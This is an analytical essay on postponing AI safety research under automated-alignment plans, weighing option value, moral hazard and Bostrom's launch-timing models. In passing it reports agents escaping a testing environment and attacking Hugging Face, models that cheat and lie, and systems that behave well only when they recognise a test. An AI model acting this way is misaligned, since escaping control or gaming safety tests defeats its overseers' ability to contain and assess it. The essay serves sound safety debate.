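# Waiting for better tools and moral hazard in postponing AI safety work

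## Plans to have AI do the safety research

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The term refers to what a system tries to do, not how skilled it is or whether its aim is good. Transformer's 2026 article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives an example of each distinction. A system can be aligned even if it is too stupid to carry out the request it is attempting, and a system that runs a huge phishing campaign for a ruthless scammer is aligned with the scammer.

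Developers still struggle to achieve this with present systems, and nobody has shown how to do it with systems much more capable than people. Some leading companies plan to address the problem by building AI systems that are good at alignment research and having them do most of the research needed to align their more capable successors. This approach is called automated alignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a critical paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls it "a leading proposal" for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts.

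Under this plan, developers postpone safety research they could do now because they expect to do it better or with fewer resources later. People often defer work for good reasons, but they also defer it because someone else will bear the harm if it never gets done. The two can look the same from the outside.

### Why people alone may be too slow

Alignment is a small field. Transformer cites an estimate of about 100 full-time researchers on catastrophic AI risk at the time of OpenAI's first GPT model, and about six times as many by 2025. Most of the resources in AI go into making systems faster, smarter and cheaper.

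This matters more because AI now does a good part of the work of building AI. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks on their own) for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). That figure measures time, not results, and OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up by less than such numbers suggest. The end point of the trend would be recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* describes RSI as neither here yet nor inevitable, but possibly closer than most institutions are ready for. By November, Anthropic was warning prospective shareholders that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to a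 filing quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #193*.

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher now at Anthropic, argued in a 2025 essay that if fast and plentiful AI labour goes into capabilities while safety still depends on slow and scarce human labour, the humans will probably run out of time. He says this doesn't follow if safety turns out to need only a little labour, or if developers hold capabilities back for long enough. He puts so much weight on automating safety research because he doubts that anyone will manage a long global pause.

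More human researchers would also not remove a limitation of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to align a model. In this method, people judge the model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs they rate highly. It works only as long as the judges understand what they are judging. When OpenAI announced its alignment programme in 2023, it gave this as the reason existing techniques would not work for systems much smarter than people.

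### From the "alignment MVP" to the plans of 2026

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, set out an early version of the plan in 2022. He proposed building an "alignment MVP", named after the software industry's minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that does the job. An alignment MVP is a system good enough at alignment research to take the work over from people, and aligned enough for people to rely on its results. It need not be smarter than the best human experts. Leike argued mainly that judging a proposal is often easier than coming up with one, so machines could generate a great many ideas and people could pick out the good ones. He added that if people cannot recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI help, they would also fail to adopt one from a human colleague. He acknowledged the drawback that a system only slightly different from an alignment MVP might speed up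 AI research in general more than it speeds up alignment.

Carlsmith later developed the idea by comparing two paths. On the humans-only path, people work out by themselves how to build an aligned superintelligence. On the MVP path, they first build the automated researcher, then work out the rest with its help. Building the researcher is no harder than building the aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could complete the humans-only path could also complete the MVP path. The MVP path may also be the only one people can complete.

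This looks right as a claim about which path is more likely to be open, but it is a weaker guide to timing. The argument compares two ways of getting the research done and assumes that there will be time for whichever one a developer picks. Carlsmith's own list of ways to fail includes getting the automated researcher and then lacking the time to use it, or not giving it enough computing power, money and staff. His only remedy is that developers have to put in the work and make the time. So one can accept everything he says in favour of automation and still think that a given piece of research should start today.

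OpenAI made the plan a company programme in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist. The team would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", scale it up with vast computing power, and solve the core technical problems within four years, by mid-2027. OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured. To align this first researcher, the team would use AI systems to help people evaluate the work of other AI systems, automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious structures inside the model, and deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. The team has since disbanded, and Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic.

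The plan continued after the team ended. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) describes it in almost the same terms as four years earlier. The goal is to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research, and that people trust more than themselves to do it well, rather than to align superintelligence directly. He thinks this model is in sight, partly because Claude, Anthropic's AI system, already writes nearly all of the research code. But he says the harder problem remains unsolved. Researchers are working "on easy mode" for now because they can still read and understand what today's models produce, and if AI research speeds up, they may not have long to prepare for anything harder.

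Anthropic as a company has been both more eager and less sure about automating safety research. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026) treats automation as increasingly important if safety research is to keep pace, and reports that Claude found fixes that improved benchmark scores for ten kinds of alignment failure. But in its June post on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic wrote that if AI systems come to build their own successors, how the alignment problem gets solved, or whether it does, is among the things it is least certain about.

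OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it says could also serve as an alignment researcher. It believes it has reached an intermediate goal, a "research intern" that handles well-defined tasks under human direction. In the same post, it admits that it does not yet know how to safely reach aligned, full recursive self-improvement, and that it cannot assume safety will keep up.

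The company's chief scientist makes the plainest case for deferral. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalisation, which would explain how a model trained in some situations will act in different ones. He calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment and thinks a theory is unlikely any time soon, "at least without the help of more powerful AI".

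Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, an article for Fortune, finds this essay circular because its answer to the dangers of powerful AI is to build more powerful AI. The sentence he quotes is about building defences against dangerous AI in general, and Pachocki adds that this need must not become an excuse for recklessness. But Kahn's objection does apply to the remark about generalisation. Developers need the theory to know how a more powerful system will behave, and they may need the more powerful system to get the theory. Whether this is a vicious circle depends on whether some system is strong enough to help with the theory and still weak enough for people to check without the theory. Leike thinks such a system is possible, because people will be able to follow the work of a human-level researcher in their own field. Bowkis and colleagues doubt it, and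 expect that automated research could yield safety assessments that are compelling and badly wrong, even if the AI systems are not trying to deceive anyone.

Everyone proposing this plan would still do some alignment research now, because somebody has to make the first automated researcher trustworthy. The plan defers the rest, above all the question of how to align systems that people can no longer understand.

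### Research, building and launch

A developer can postpone safety research, the building of stronger systems, or the launch of those systems. People who talk about "waiting" or "slowing down" often confuse these three delays, which have very different effects on those exposed to the risk.

A developer who leaves the theory of generalisation to a later AI has postponed research. Some have chosen not to postpone it, including the Alignment Research Center, which is working now on a theoretical fallback in case today's methods fail completely. Its leader, Paul Christiano, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to the introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he thinks nobody can yet count on any of the existing remedies for models that cheat and lie.

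Anthropic wants the world to have the option of postponing stronger systems, by training them later or more slowly, so that alignment research can catch up. It expects that it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In 2026, staff of the major Western AI companies, including several chief scientists and co-founders, asked the US government to support an international effort on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Jack Clark of Anthropic reproduced their signed statement in full.

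A partial pause may postpone less than it appears to. In July 2026, after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it put extra security restrictions on one of them, GPT-6 Astra. Over the next week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but the amount going to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI interprets this as a sign that researchers move computing power to other uses when new controls come in. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by mid-November.

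Launch here means the step after which a dangerous system can no longer be recalled. It could come before public release, during internal use or even training, if the system gets out of its developer's control. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had broken out of a testing environment, as Kahn recounts. That attack was not a launch in this sense, because OpenAI could still shut things down, but it shows that a system can do damage outside the company without anyone deciding to release it. A developer who promises only to delay release may therefore have promised too little.

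The danger in automated alignment comes mostly from postponing safety research while continuing to build AI at full speed, because the risk grows in the meantime. Postponing both would be safer, but the better tools for the research are themselves stronger AI systems, which somebody has to build. At best, the developer builds a useful automated researcher, then stops or slows down and does the deferred work before going further. Leike's 2022 drawback applies here, since a system that can do the deferred work can probably also do the research needed to build more powerful systems.

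### A patient and a landlord

A patient who needs an operation for a slow-growing tumour decides to wait until spring, when a surgeon with a much better record will join the hospital. A landlord who knows that the wiring in one of his houses is old also decides to wait until spring, when an electrician who would do the job better and for less money is free. Unlike the patient's decision, his puts the other people who sleep in the house at risk.

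The delay is the same and so is the reason for it. But the patient has to live with both the better operation and the chance that the tumour spreads in the meantime, while the landlord keeps the saving and his tenants face most of the danger from a fire. This does not prove that he is careless. If the wiring will almost certainly last the winter, and the electrician really is coming, he might wait even if his own children slept there. (Nor is the patient bound to be wise. People put off operations because they are frightened.)

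Any plan to defer safety work should be judged by whether a party that bore the whole loss would also wait. An AI developer resembles a landlord who puts off repairing the wiring in a building where other people live, since much of the loss would fall on others. Unlike the landlord, the developer's own people would bear some of the loss, which gives it more reason to act early. But the developer also keeps building more capable systems while the safety work is postponed, which increases the danger of waiting.

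Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more, and it is a large part of any honest case for waiting. Moral hazard is taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss and cannot observe the care taken or write it into a contract. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who carries it out. Under automated alignment, the developer is an agent for a public that relies on it to build safely, and also a principal to the AI system that will do the research.

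## The value of postponing an irreversible step

In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of keeping a choice open, mostly by thinking about land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered a wild area, such as a valley that could be flooded for a reservoir. An owner who leaves the valley alone this year can still flood it next year, but flooding it cannot be undone. Arrow and Fisher showed that if people will know more next year about what the valley is worth, waiting has a benefit that a comparison of average returns misses, even for an owner who is indifferent to risk. Claude Henry (1974) independently reached much the same result, finding that a planner who replaces uncertain future payoffs with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

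Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck (1994) applied the idea to companies in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that can build a factory now or later holds something like a financial option, a right to buy at a set price without an obligation to do so. Building the factory today uses up that option, so the expected profit must exceed zero by at least the option's value.

### A launch with and without the power to refuse

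Suppose that launching an AI system is worth 100 if the system is safe and costs 300 if it is not, and that the chance of its being safe is 80 percent. The developer in this example gets all of the gain and bears all of the loss, so moral hazard does not come into it. Launching now is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20.

That is more than zero, so a developer who looked only at the average would launch.

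Now suppose that the developer can wait one period and will then know whether the system is safe. Payoffs in the next period count for 0.9 of what they would count today. If the system is safe, the developer launches it and gets 100. If it is dangerous, the developer keeps it switched off and gets nothing. Waiting is worth

0.9 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0) = 72.

Waiting is no longer the better choice if nobody can call off the launch, perhaps because the company has promised the product to customers or investors. The developer waits just as long and learns just as much, but launches even if the news is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, slightly less than launching today.

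The difference between 72 and 18 comes entirely from the launches that the developer refuses (0.9 × 0.2 × 300 = 54). If the developer could not refuse, waiting would only delay the payoff.

Tests miss some dangerous systems, and managers sometimes overrule the tests. Let q be the chance that the developer both recognises a dangerous system and then refuses to launch it, and assume that no safe system ever fails the test. Waiting is worth 18 + 54q, which is more than 20 once q is above about 4 percent. With a possible loss this large, even a poor test is worth waiting one period for. But q depends on both the quality of the test and the willingness to act on it. If a test catches nine dangerous systems in ten and managers heed it one time in twenty, q is 4.5 percent and the wait is barely worthwhile.

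The option not to launch is more valuable when outcomes are more uncertain. Tewari (2026) proves a version of this in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* for companies deciding when to adopt AI. If the best and worst outcomes move further apart while the average stays the same, waiting gains value but committing now does not. In the example above, if a safe launch is worth 150 and a dangerous one is worth −500, launching now is still worth 20, but waiting is worth 108.

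The value of postponing a launch is not a reason to postpone the safety work. Waiting is worth 72 only because somebody finds out during the wait whether the system is safe. If everyone puts that off too, the developer faces the same guess a period later, and waiting is worth 18. Postponing the launch keeps the choice of whether to launch open, but the developer loses that choice if the test is postponed and the launch date stays fixed.

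Tewari draws a similar distinction in a model where a firm can commit, wait, or run a pilot. A pilot costs a limited amount and gives the firm information it can use when it decides later. Running one is better than plain waiting whenever that information is worth more than the pilot costs. Safety research done before a launch resembles a pilot in this respect, although some of it may still be cheaper to do later.

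### What makes a delay an option

Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal (2004) argued that many projects with stages do not qualify as options, though businesses like to describe any such project as one. Tewari summarises their conditions as requiring that the holder have a credible right, a limited downside and a meaningful decision still to make.

A firm that is considering buying AI software easily meets these conditions. In Tewari's model, which leaves out competition between firms, waiting is never worth less than zero because the firm can always decline to buy. An AI developer has no such guarantee, because it can only prevent the launch of its own system. If a rival launches a similar one, the developer may suffer the same catastrophe as everyone else.

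The downside of waiting may not be limited either. A firm loses little by putting off a software purchase, but a developer that holds back a powerful AI system has to keep it under control in the meantime. If the system escapes first, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face attack, the developer may no longer be able to make the decision it postponed.

Some possible result must also be enough to stop the launch. A company can check this before the wait begins by writing down which findings would make it refuse to launch and who has the authority to refuse. If nobody can name such a finding, the planned review is the version of waiting worth 18.

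### Precaution can also be irreversible

Work on climate change showed that the prospect of learning more can justify either more or less action now. The early papers on option value seem to favour caution whenever harm is permanent, which is too simple. Charles Kolstad (1996) pointed out that climate policy involves two kinds of commitment. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, which is a reason to cut emissions before the science is settled. But a country that builds expensive clean power plants cannot get its money back if warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait. The permanence of the gas matters to today's decision only if people might later want to remove some of it. Alistair Ulph and David Ulph (1997) likewise found that the result of Arrow, Fisher and Henry does not automatically carry over to global warming.

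By Kolstad's standard, launching a dangerous AI system is a clear case for caution, since anyone who had done it would want to take it back. But his point about sunk costs applies to safeguards. Take the same launch as before, fixed for the next period, with no way to call it off. A safeguard costs 30 and makes a dangerous system safe, so that it pays 100 like any other. Buying it today is worth 0.9 × 100 − 30 = 60. A developer who waits for the news and buys the safeguard only if the system is dangerous does better:

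0.9 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70) = 84.6.

The developer gains because the safeguard is unnecessary four times out of five. So a safeguard can have option value of its own, but only if the developer still has time to build it between the bad news and the launch. Otherwise, the plan is worth 18 again.

Postponing the safeguard is better than buying it today only if the developer is more than 63 percent sure of getting it in time. If a dangerous launch would lose 3,000 instead of 300, the developer has to be more than 95 percent sure. With a large enough loss, almost any doubt about getting the safeguard later outweighs the saving from waiting.

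Waiting to launch can also do permanent harm. In the meantime, people die of diseases that a well-aligned superintelligence might have cured, and a war or an engineered pandemic may come first. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that delay tends to lower the total risk to humanity's survival if the risk from AI is large compared with all the others, and to raise it if the risk from AI is comparatively small.

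### How much risk to accept at launch

A simple rule for this trade-off comes from a model by Binder (2021), one of the forerunners cited in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). In the model, each year without superintelligence carries a small chance d that some other disaster wipes out humanity, and a successful launch removes this risk for good. The launch itself has a chance p of being fatal, which safety work reduces at a steady rate k per year.

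Humanity survives to year t with probability e^(−dt), and a launch at that point succeeds with probability 1 − p. The chance that both happen is

e^(−dt) × (1 − p).

Another year of waiting costs a fraction d of the chance of success, or d(1 − p). It also reduces the launch risk by about kp. Waiting is worthwhile as long as kp is larger than d(1 − p), and the two are equal when

p = d / (d + k).

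If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year and the launch risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best time to launch is when the launch risk reaches about 1 percent. The starting risk affects only how long that takes. From 20 percent, it takes about 30 years.

The rule is easy to misuse, because k depends on how much safety work people do. Suppose that a developer neglects the work, and the launch risk falls by only 1 percent a year. The formula then gives a launch risk of about 9 percent instead of 1 percent. This is correct as arithmetic, since there is less to gain from waiting when nobody is making progress. But a developer could use it to justify a dangerous launch by pointing to its own neglect. The rule is a sound guide only for someone who has first asked how large k could be. (The choice of d matters too. A developer that worries about its own survival, and not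 only humanity's, will use a higher figure and accept more risk.)

### Timing a launch for people alive now

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to make AI risk a serious subject, gives the most detailed models of when to launch superintelligence in a 2026 working paper. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and counts only the interests of people alive today.

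Bostrom's first model leaves out timing and compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

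He then lets the launch risk fall over time. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. Safety work reduces the launch risk at a continuous rate r. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk reaches

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

This is nearly the same as Binder's rule, but it uses each person's own chance of dying instead of the chance of human extinction, which makes the acceptable risk much higher. If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, the acceptable risk is about 19 percent, compared with 1 percent in the earlier example.

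Here are some of the optimal delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with no discount on later years of life:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
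| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when progress is very fast or very slow, and longest in between. Fast progress finishes the work soon, but if progress is slow, people die while they wait and get little safety in return.

The model gives little guidance when safety progress is slow, which is when people would most want it, because the best launch date then depends heavily on the other assumptions. For example, if the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work removes 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, it is best in the basic model to launch immediately. If people value each later year of life 3 percent less than the year before, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, an immediate launch is best again. Adding moderate risk aversion makes the best wait 4.4 years, when the risk is still 48 percent.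 If safety work instead removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the same changes only move the best wait between about 7 and 11 years.

### The burst of progress before launch

Safety work is unlikely to proceed at a constant rate. Before an advanced system exists, researchers must study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once the advanced system exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this point, followed by slower gains as researchers run out of easy problems.

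He turns this into a schedule. For the first 3.6 months after the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent. It falls by 25 percent over the next year, by 5 or 10 percent a year for five years after that, and by 2 percent a year from then on. Together, the two fast phases cut the risk by nearly half in 1.3 years. In the scenario where the system is available today and the third phase runs at 5 percent a year, the optimal pauses are as follows:

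- no pause for a risk of 1 percent
- 3.6 months for a risk of 5 percent
- 1.3 years for a risk of 20 or 50 percent
- 6.3 years for a risk of 80 percent or more.

Binder's rule helps to explain why these pauses end exactly where the phases do. The acceptable risk rises when progress slows. With the same discount rate and quality of life, but no aversion to risk, the formula in Bostrom's appendix gives an acceptable risk of about 3 percent in the first phase, 12 percent in the second and 37 percent in the third. A system that started at 50 percent risk is down to 26 percent after 1.3 years, when the third phase begins. Launching it then becomes acceptable because further waiting reduces the risk more slowly, even though the system is no safer than it was the day before.

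The length of the pause therefore depends largely on Bostrom's assumptions. He chose the rates to illustrate the idea and did not estimate them from data. If the burst of progress lasts three years instead of one, the best pause will probably be longer. If the burst never comes, because researchers cannot trust the new system's reports about itself, there is much less reason to hurry to build that system.

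He also considers a planner who can make the system arrive sooner. In many scenarios this is the best choice, because the fast phases begin earlier and fewer people die before the launch. This is the first half of his motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For example, if a system would normally arrive in 20 years, and its launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year until then, the best plan in the model is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch.

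That plan depends heavily on the pause. If the system arrives after 20 years, the risk has already fallen to about 18 percent. If it arrives today and the developer pauses, the risk at launch is 26 percent, which Bostrom's planner accepts because people get the benefits almost two decades sooner. If it arrives today and nobody pauses, the risk is 50 percent. Anyone who speeds up development because of this model is relying on somebody still being able to pause before launch.

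### Tests that can change the decision

The planner knows the risk in the models so far, but not in Bostrom's version with safety tests. In that version, the system's initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels from 1 to 99 percent. The planner runs a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk, so a system with a risk of 80 percent fails 80 percent of the time. After each result, the planner updates the odds of each risk level and decides whether to launch or keep working.

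The seven risk levels average 50 percent. If a system passed a test before any safety work had reduced its risk, that one result would lower the planner's average to about 20 percent, because the riskiest systems seldom pass. But such tests do not distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk very well.

Tests can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. In one scenario, they delay the average launch from 1.3 to 3.2 years after the system exists, and the average risk falls from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another, they bring the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the risk rises from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. The planner is better off with tests in both cases because, as in the worked example earlier, systems that pass are launched and systems that fail are held back. Bostrom warns that tests have value only if those in charge are willing and able to let the results affect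 the launch.

He also assumes, optimistically, that the chance of failing a test always equals the true risk. A system that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would pass more often than its true risk warrants. Repeated passes would then make the planner more confident even though the risk had not fallen.

### Why a short pause, and why late

Bostrom wants the pause to come late because each month of work achieves more once researchers have the real system. He wants it short because the gains soon shrink while people keep dying. The world might also become more dangerous around that time if nearly finished systems help people make weapons or start wars. In the scenario above, doubling the death rate cuts the best pause for a 20 percent risk from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

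His other reasons are practical. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause again. Work may move to less careful companies or countries. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may jump ahead suddenly when the pause ends. A pause may also become a permanent ban without anyone deciding on one. He compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water because every day looks like a bad day to begin. He does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

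Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause until it has used up its lead over competitors. No government has to enforce this kind of pause, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But the lead may be only a few months. On his schedule, a 3.6-month pause would reduce a 50 percent risk to 35 percent. A longer pause would require other developers to agree, and Bostrom accepts that a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs might be workable.

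### Does the case survive outside its assumptions?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole exercise. He calls the restriction to people alive today a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom tell alarmed readers that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving future generations for a later paper that may never appear.

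Bostrom told other critics who made a similar complaint online that he would not call this moral view correct, but that it may be part of a better one and is worth studying separately. He added that governments already decide on a narrower basis, since they care rather little about people in other countries. His critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any will exist.

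His defence is reasonable as a description of how philosophers work, but the results change a great deal if one gives future people even a little weight. In the basic model, the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. People alive today do best if the launch comes after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19 percent, which gives them a life expectancy of about 910 years. If they would give up a tenth of that to make it more likely that humanity has a future, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6 percent.

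The effect on the late pause is even larger. With the same burst of progress, a starting risk of 50 percent, a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, and humanity's survival as the only concern, Binder's rule gives a best pause of about 78 years, compared with 1.3 under Bostrom's own settings. Hardly anyone expects a pause to hold for that long, and some of Bostrom's practical objections would fully apply to it. His advice to pause once the real system exists makes sense on either moral view, because that is when safety work goes fastest. But his claim that a short pause is enough depends on counting only people alive today, or on believing that a longer one would go wrong.

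Critics have also asked whether people's interests consist only of length and quality of life. Häggström doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 percent chance of human extinction in return for living to 1,000. People may want their children to outlive them, or want the world to go on. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because the young would accept an earlier launch for the sake of their parents and the old would accept a later one for their grandchildren. This argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

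Another objection is based on one of Bostrom's footnotes, which allows the launch risk to be read as the share of the population that dies. On that reading, a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is equivalent in his simplest model to certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for centuries. Most people would find the second option monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it may leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises and was not meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. He also noted that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not. This is a fair answer for the 97 percent figure, but his more complicated models still lead to launches at risks of 20 percent or more, and the same comparison applies to them.

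Some critics say that he gives too little weight to other ways of extending life. He does model what happens if the death rate before launch falls to the level he expects afterwards. In the scenario with a 50 percent risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 with a lower discount rate. But he doesn't estimate how likely such medical progress is. In reply to critics, he agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but said that progress so far has been slow.

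Häggström is somewhat unfair in saying that the paper mostly favours rushing ahead. In the table above, some delay is always justified if the starting risk is at least 20 percent and safety work removes at least 10 percent of the risk each year. His complaint applies much more to the advice to reach the dangerous capability quickly than to the advice on when to launch.

Häggström's point about consent is harder to answer by changing the numbers. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step, though he does not ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom's surgical patient weighs the odds and decides for himself, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would be deciding for everybody, including people who would rather have waited until it was safer.

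## Which safety research gains from waiting

Bostrom's models treat safety work as one activity that lowers the risk at some rate, but safety research ranges from programming tests for today's models to working out what could go wrong in systems nobody has built. Better tools will make some of this work much easier and hardly change the rest, so a developer who is right to postpone one project may be badly wrong to postpone another.

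### Why later work can be worth more

People see distant dangers less clearly than close ones. The philosopher Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, calls this nearsightedness. He imagines someone who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safe, then finds that AI was not the main danger, that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. She could not reasonably have predicted this, but starting so early exposed her to bad luck. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, partly because later researchers would have better tools.

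Ord's estimate assumed that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years away, because the median expert in a survey he cites gave 2040 as the year when roughly human-level AI would have a 50 percent chance of existing. Someone who studies current models is probably studying close relatives of the automated researcher that OpenAI plans for 2028, and is much less likely to be working on the wrong problem than the researcher in Ord's estimate. By Ord's reasoning, direct work is best done close to when the risk arrives, so much of it should be under way now.

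The prospect of better tools is a separate reason to wait. A probe sent to another star in 2025 could arrive after one sent in 2040, because the later probe would have a better engine. Similarly, if AI halves coding time every year, a project that takes 100 days of coding now will take 25 days in two years. A researcher with more ideas than time should postpone such projects unless there is a clear reason to do them now.

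One safety researcher applied this rule to his own papers from 2024 and judged that half of them were mistimed, though other researchers had cited some of the papers heavily. One paper had tested attacks and defences on models that soon went out of date. The same study would have cost less and produced more relevant results in 2026. But he also thought the work had made him a stronger researcher, which waiting would not have done.

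The yearly halving is an assumption, and it applies only to coding time. If coding makes up 80 of a project's 100 days, the whole project takes 40 days after two years, because the other 20 days don't shrink. If coding makes up only 20 days, the project still takes 85. Each year of waiting also saves less than the one before. The coding-heavy project falls from 100 days to 60, then 40, then 30. Leike says Claude already writes nearly all of the research code at Anthropic, so developers may have already gained much of this saving.

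### Why some work has to start early

Ord also gives four reasons to do some kinds of work sooner. One is course setting. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it today prevents more wasted effort than correcting it in five years. Another is self-improvement, such as training or better organisation, which brings benefits for longer if it comes earlier. A third is growth, which means using labour now to get more labour later, for example by raising money or persuading other people to join. Ord thinks an early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred extra hours of work.

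These arguments have also changed since 2014 because less time is left. A field that grows by 20 percent a year takes more than 12 years to become ten times as large, and grows by only 44 percent in two years. Recruiting people still helps, but a developer with a plan for 2028 cannot expect the kind of return Ord had in mind. Course setting is less affected, because a correction can take effect immediately.

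Ord's remaining reason for starting early is serial depth. Some work has to be done in sequence, like building the floors of a skyscraper, so adding workers at the end cannot make up for a late start. He was less sure of this argument than of the others. The business examples he knew suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most, and he did not know how this compared with the danger of working on the wrong problem.

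Byrnes (2023), in *"Endgame Safety" for AGI*, is much more confident that time matters. He uses "endgame safety" for the work people do in the last moments before, or even after, they have AI that could get irreversibly out of control. He agrees that some work has to wait until then, since nobody can check a system's source code for errors before the code exists. But he rejects the conclusion that the field should therefore move resources from present to later research.

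In his view, people working in the endgame will know more about the system but will be short of time, because a less careful developer may launch if they do not. Hiring ten times as many people will not make the work go ten times as fast, and new staff need training. Clearing up confused concepts may take years, and persuading others to accept the results may take years more. Complicated tools also take time to design, build and debug. Even researchers who can see a dangerous fault may not know how to remove it. They might train a deceptive system to hide its deception better, or discover that the whole design is wrong when it is too late to start again.

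AI systems that can do research would weaken part of this argument. A developer can copy such a system without training each copy, and the system may work through a chain of reasoning faster than a person can. So pure theory might need less calendar time than Byrnes expects. The argument is stronger for work that depends on the speed of people and institutions, such as agreeing on what counts as adequate evidence of safety or getting a government to adopt a rule. Experiments that require long training runs will also take time, however quickly an AI can plan them.

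Byrnes also objects to hurrying the endgame along so that safety researchers can start on it. He compares this to having them all hibernate for the years it cuts out, when they could have worked during those years and still done the endgame work afterwards. Bostrom's plan to build the system immediately is open to this objection, since it accepts a higher risk at launch. A reader who supported Byrnes conceded that if machine learning had stopped at its 2007 level for 50 years, alignment researchers would eventually have run out of progress to make without stronger systems to study.

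### What human research adds when AI does most of it

If AI systems end up doing most alignment research, the value of human work today depends on how it combines with theirs. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a forum post, compares two simple models of this, one in which the contributions add and one in which they multiply.

In the additive model, total research is the sum of human and AI research. If people do 100 units of research before automated researchers arrive, and AI then does 10,000, the total is 10,100. Ten percent more human research would raise the total to 10,110, an increase of about 0.1 percent. Early research hardly matters in this model unless the total falls just short of what is needed.

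In the multiplicative model, people can use only the AI research that they can direct and judge, so if they understood nothing about the subject, they could use none of it. Suppose that after 100 units of their own research, they understand the subject well enough to make good use of a fifth of the AI's 10,000 units, or 2,000 units. If this share grows in proportion to their own research, then 10 more units raise it to 22 percent, and usable output rises to 2,200. The 10 extra units of human work therefore add 200 usable units. (The post suggests a round figure of ten times as much, also without evidence.)

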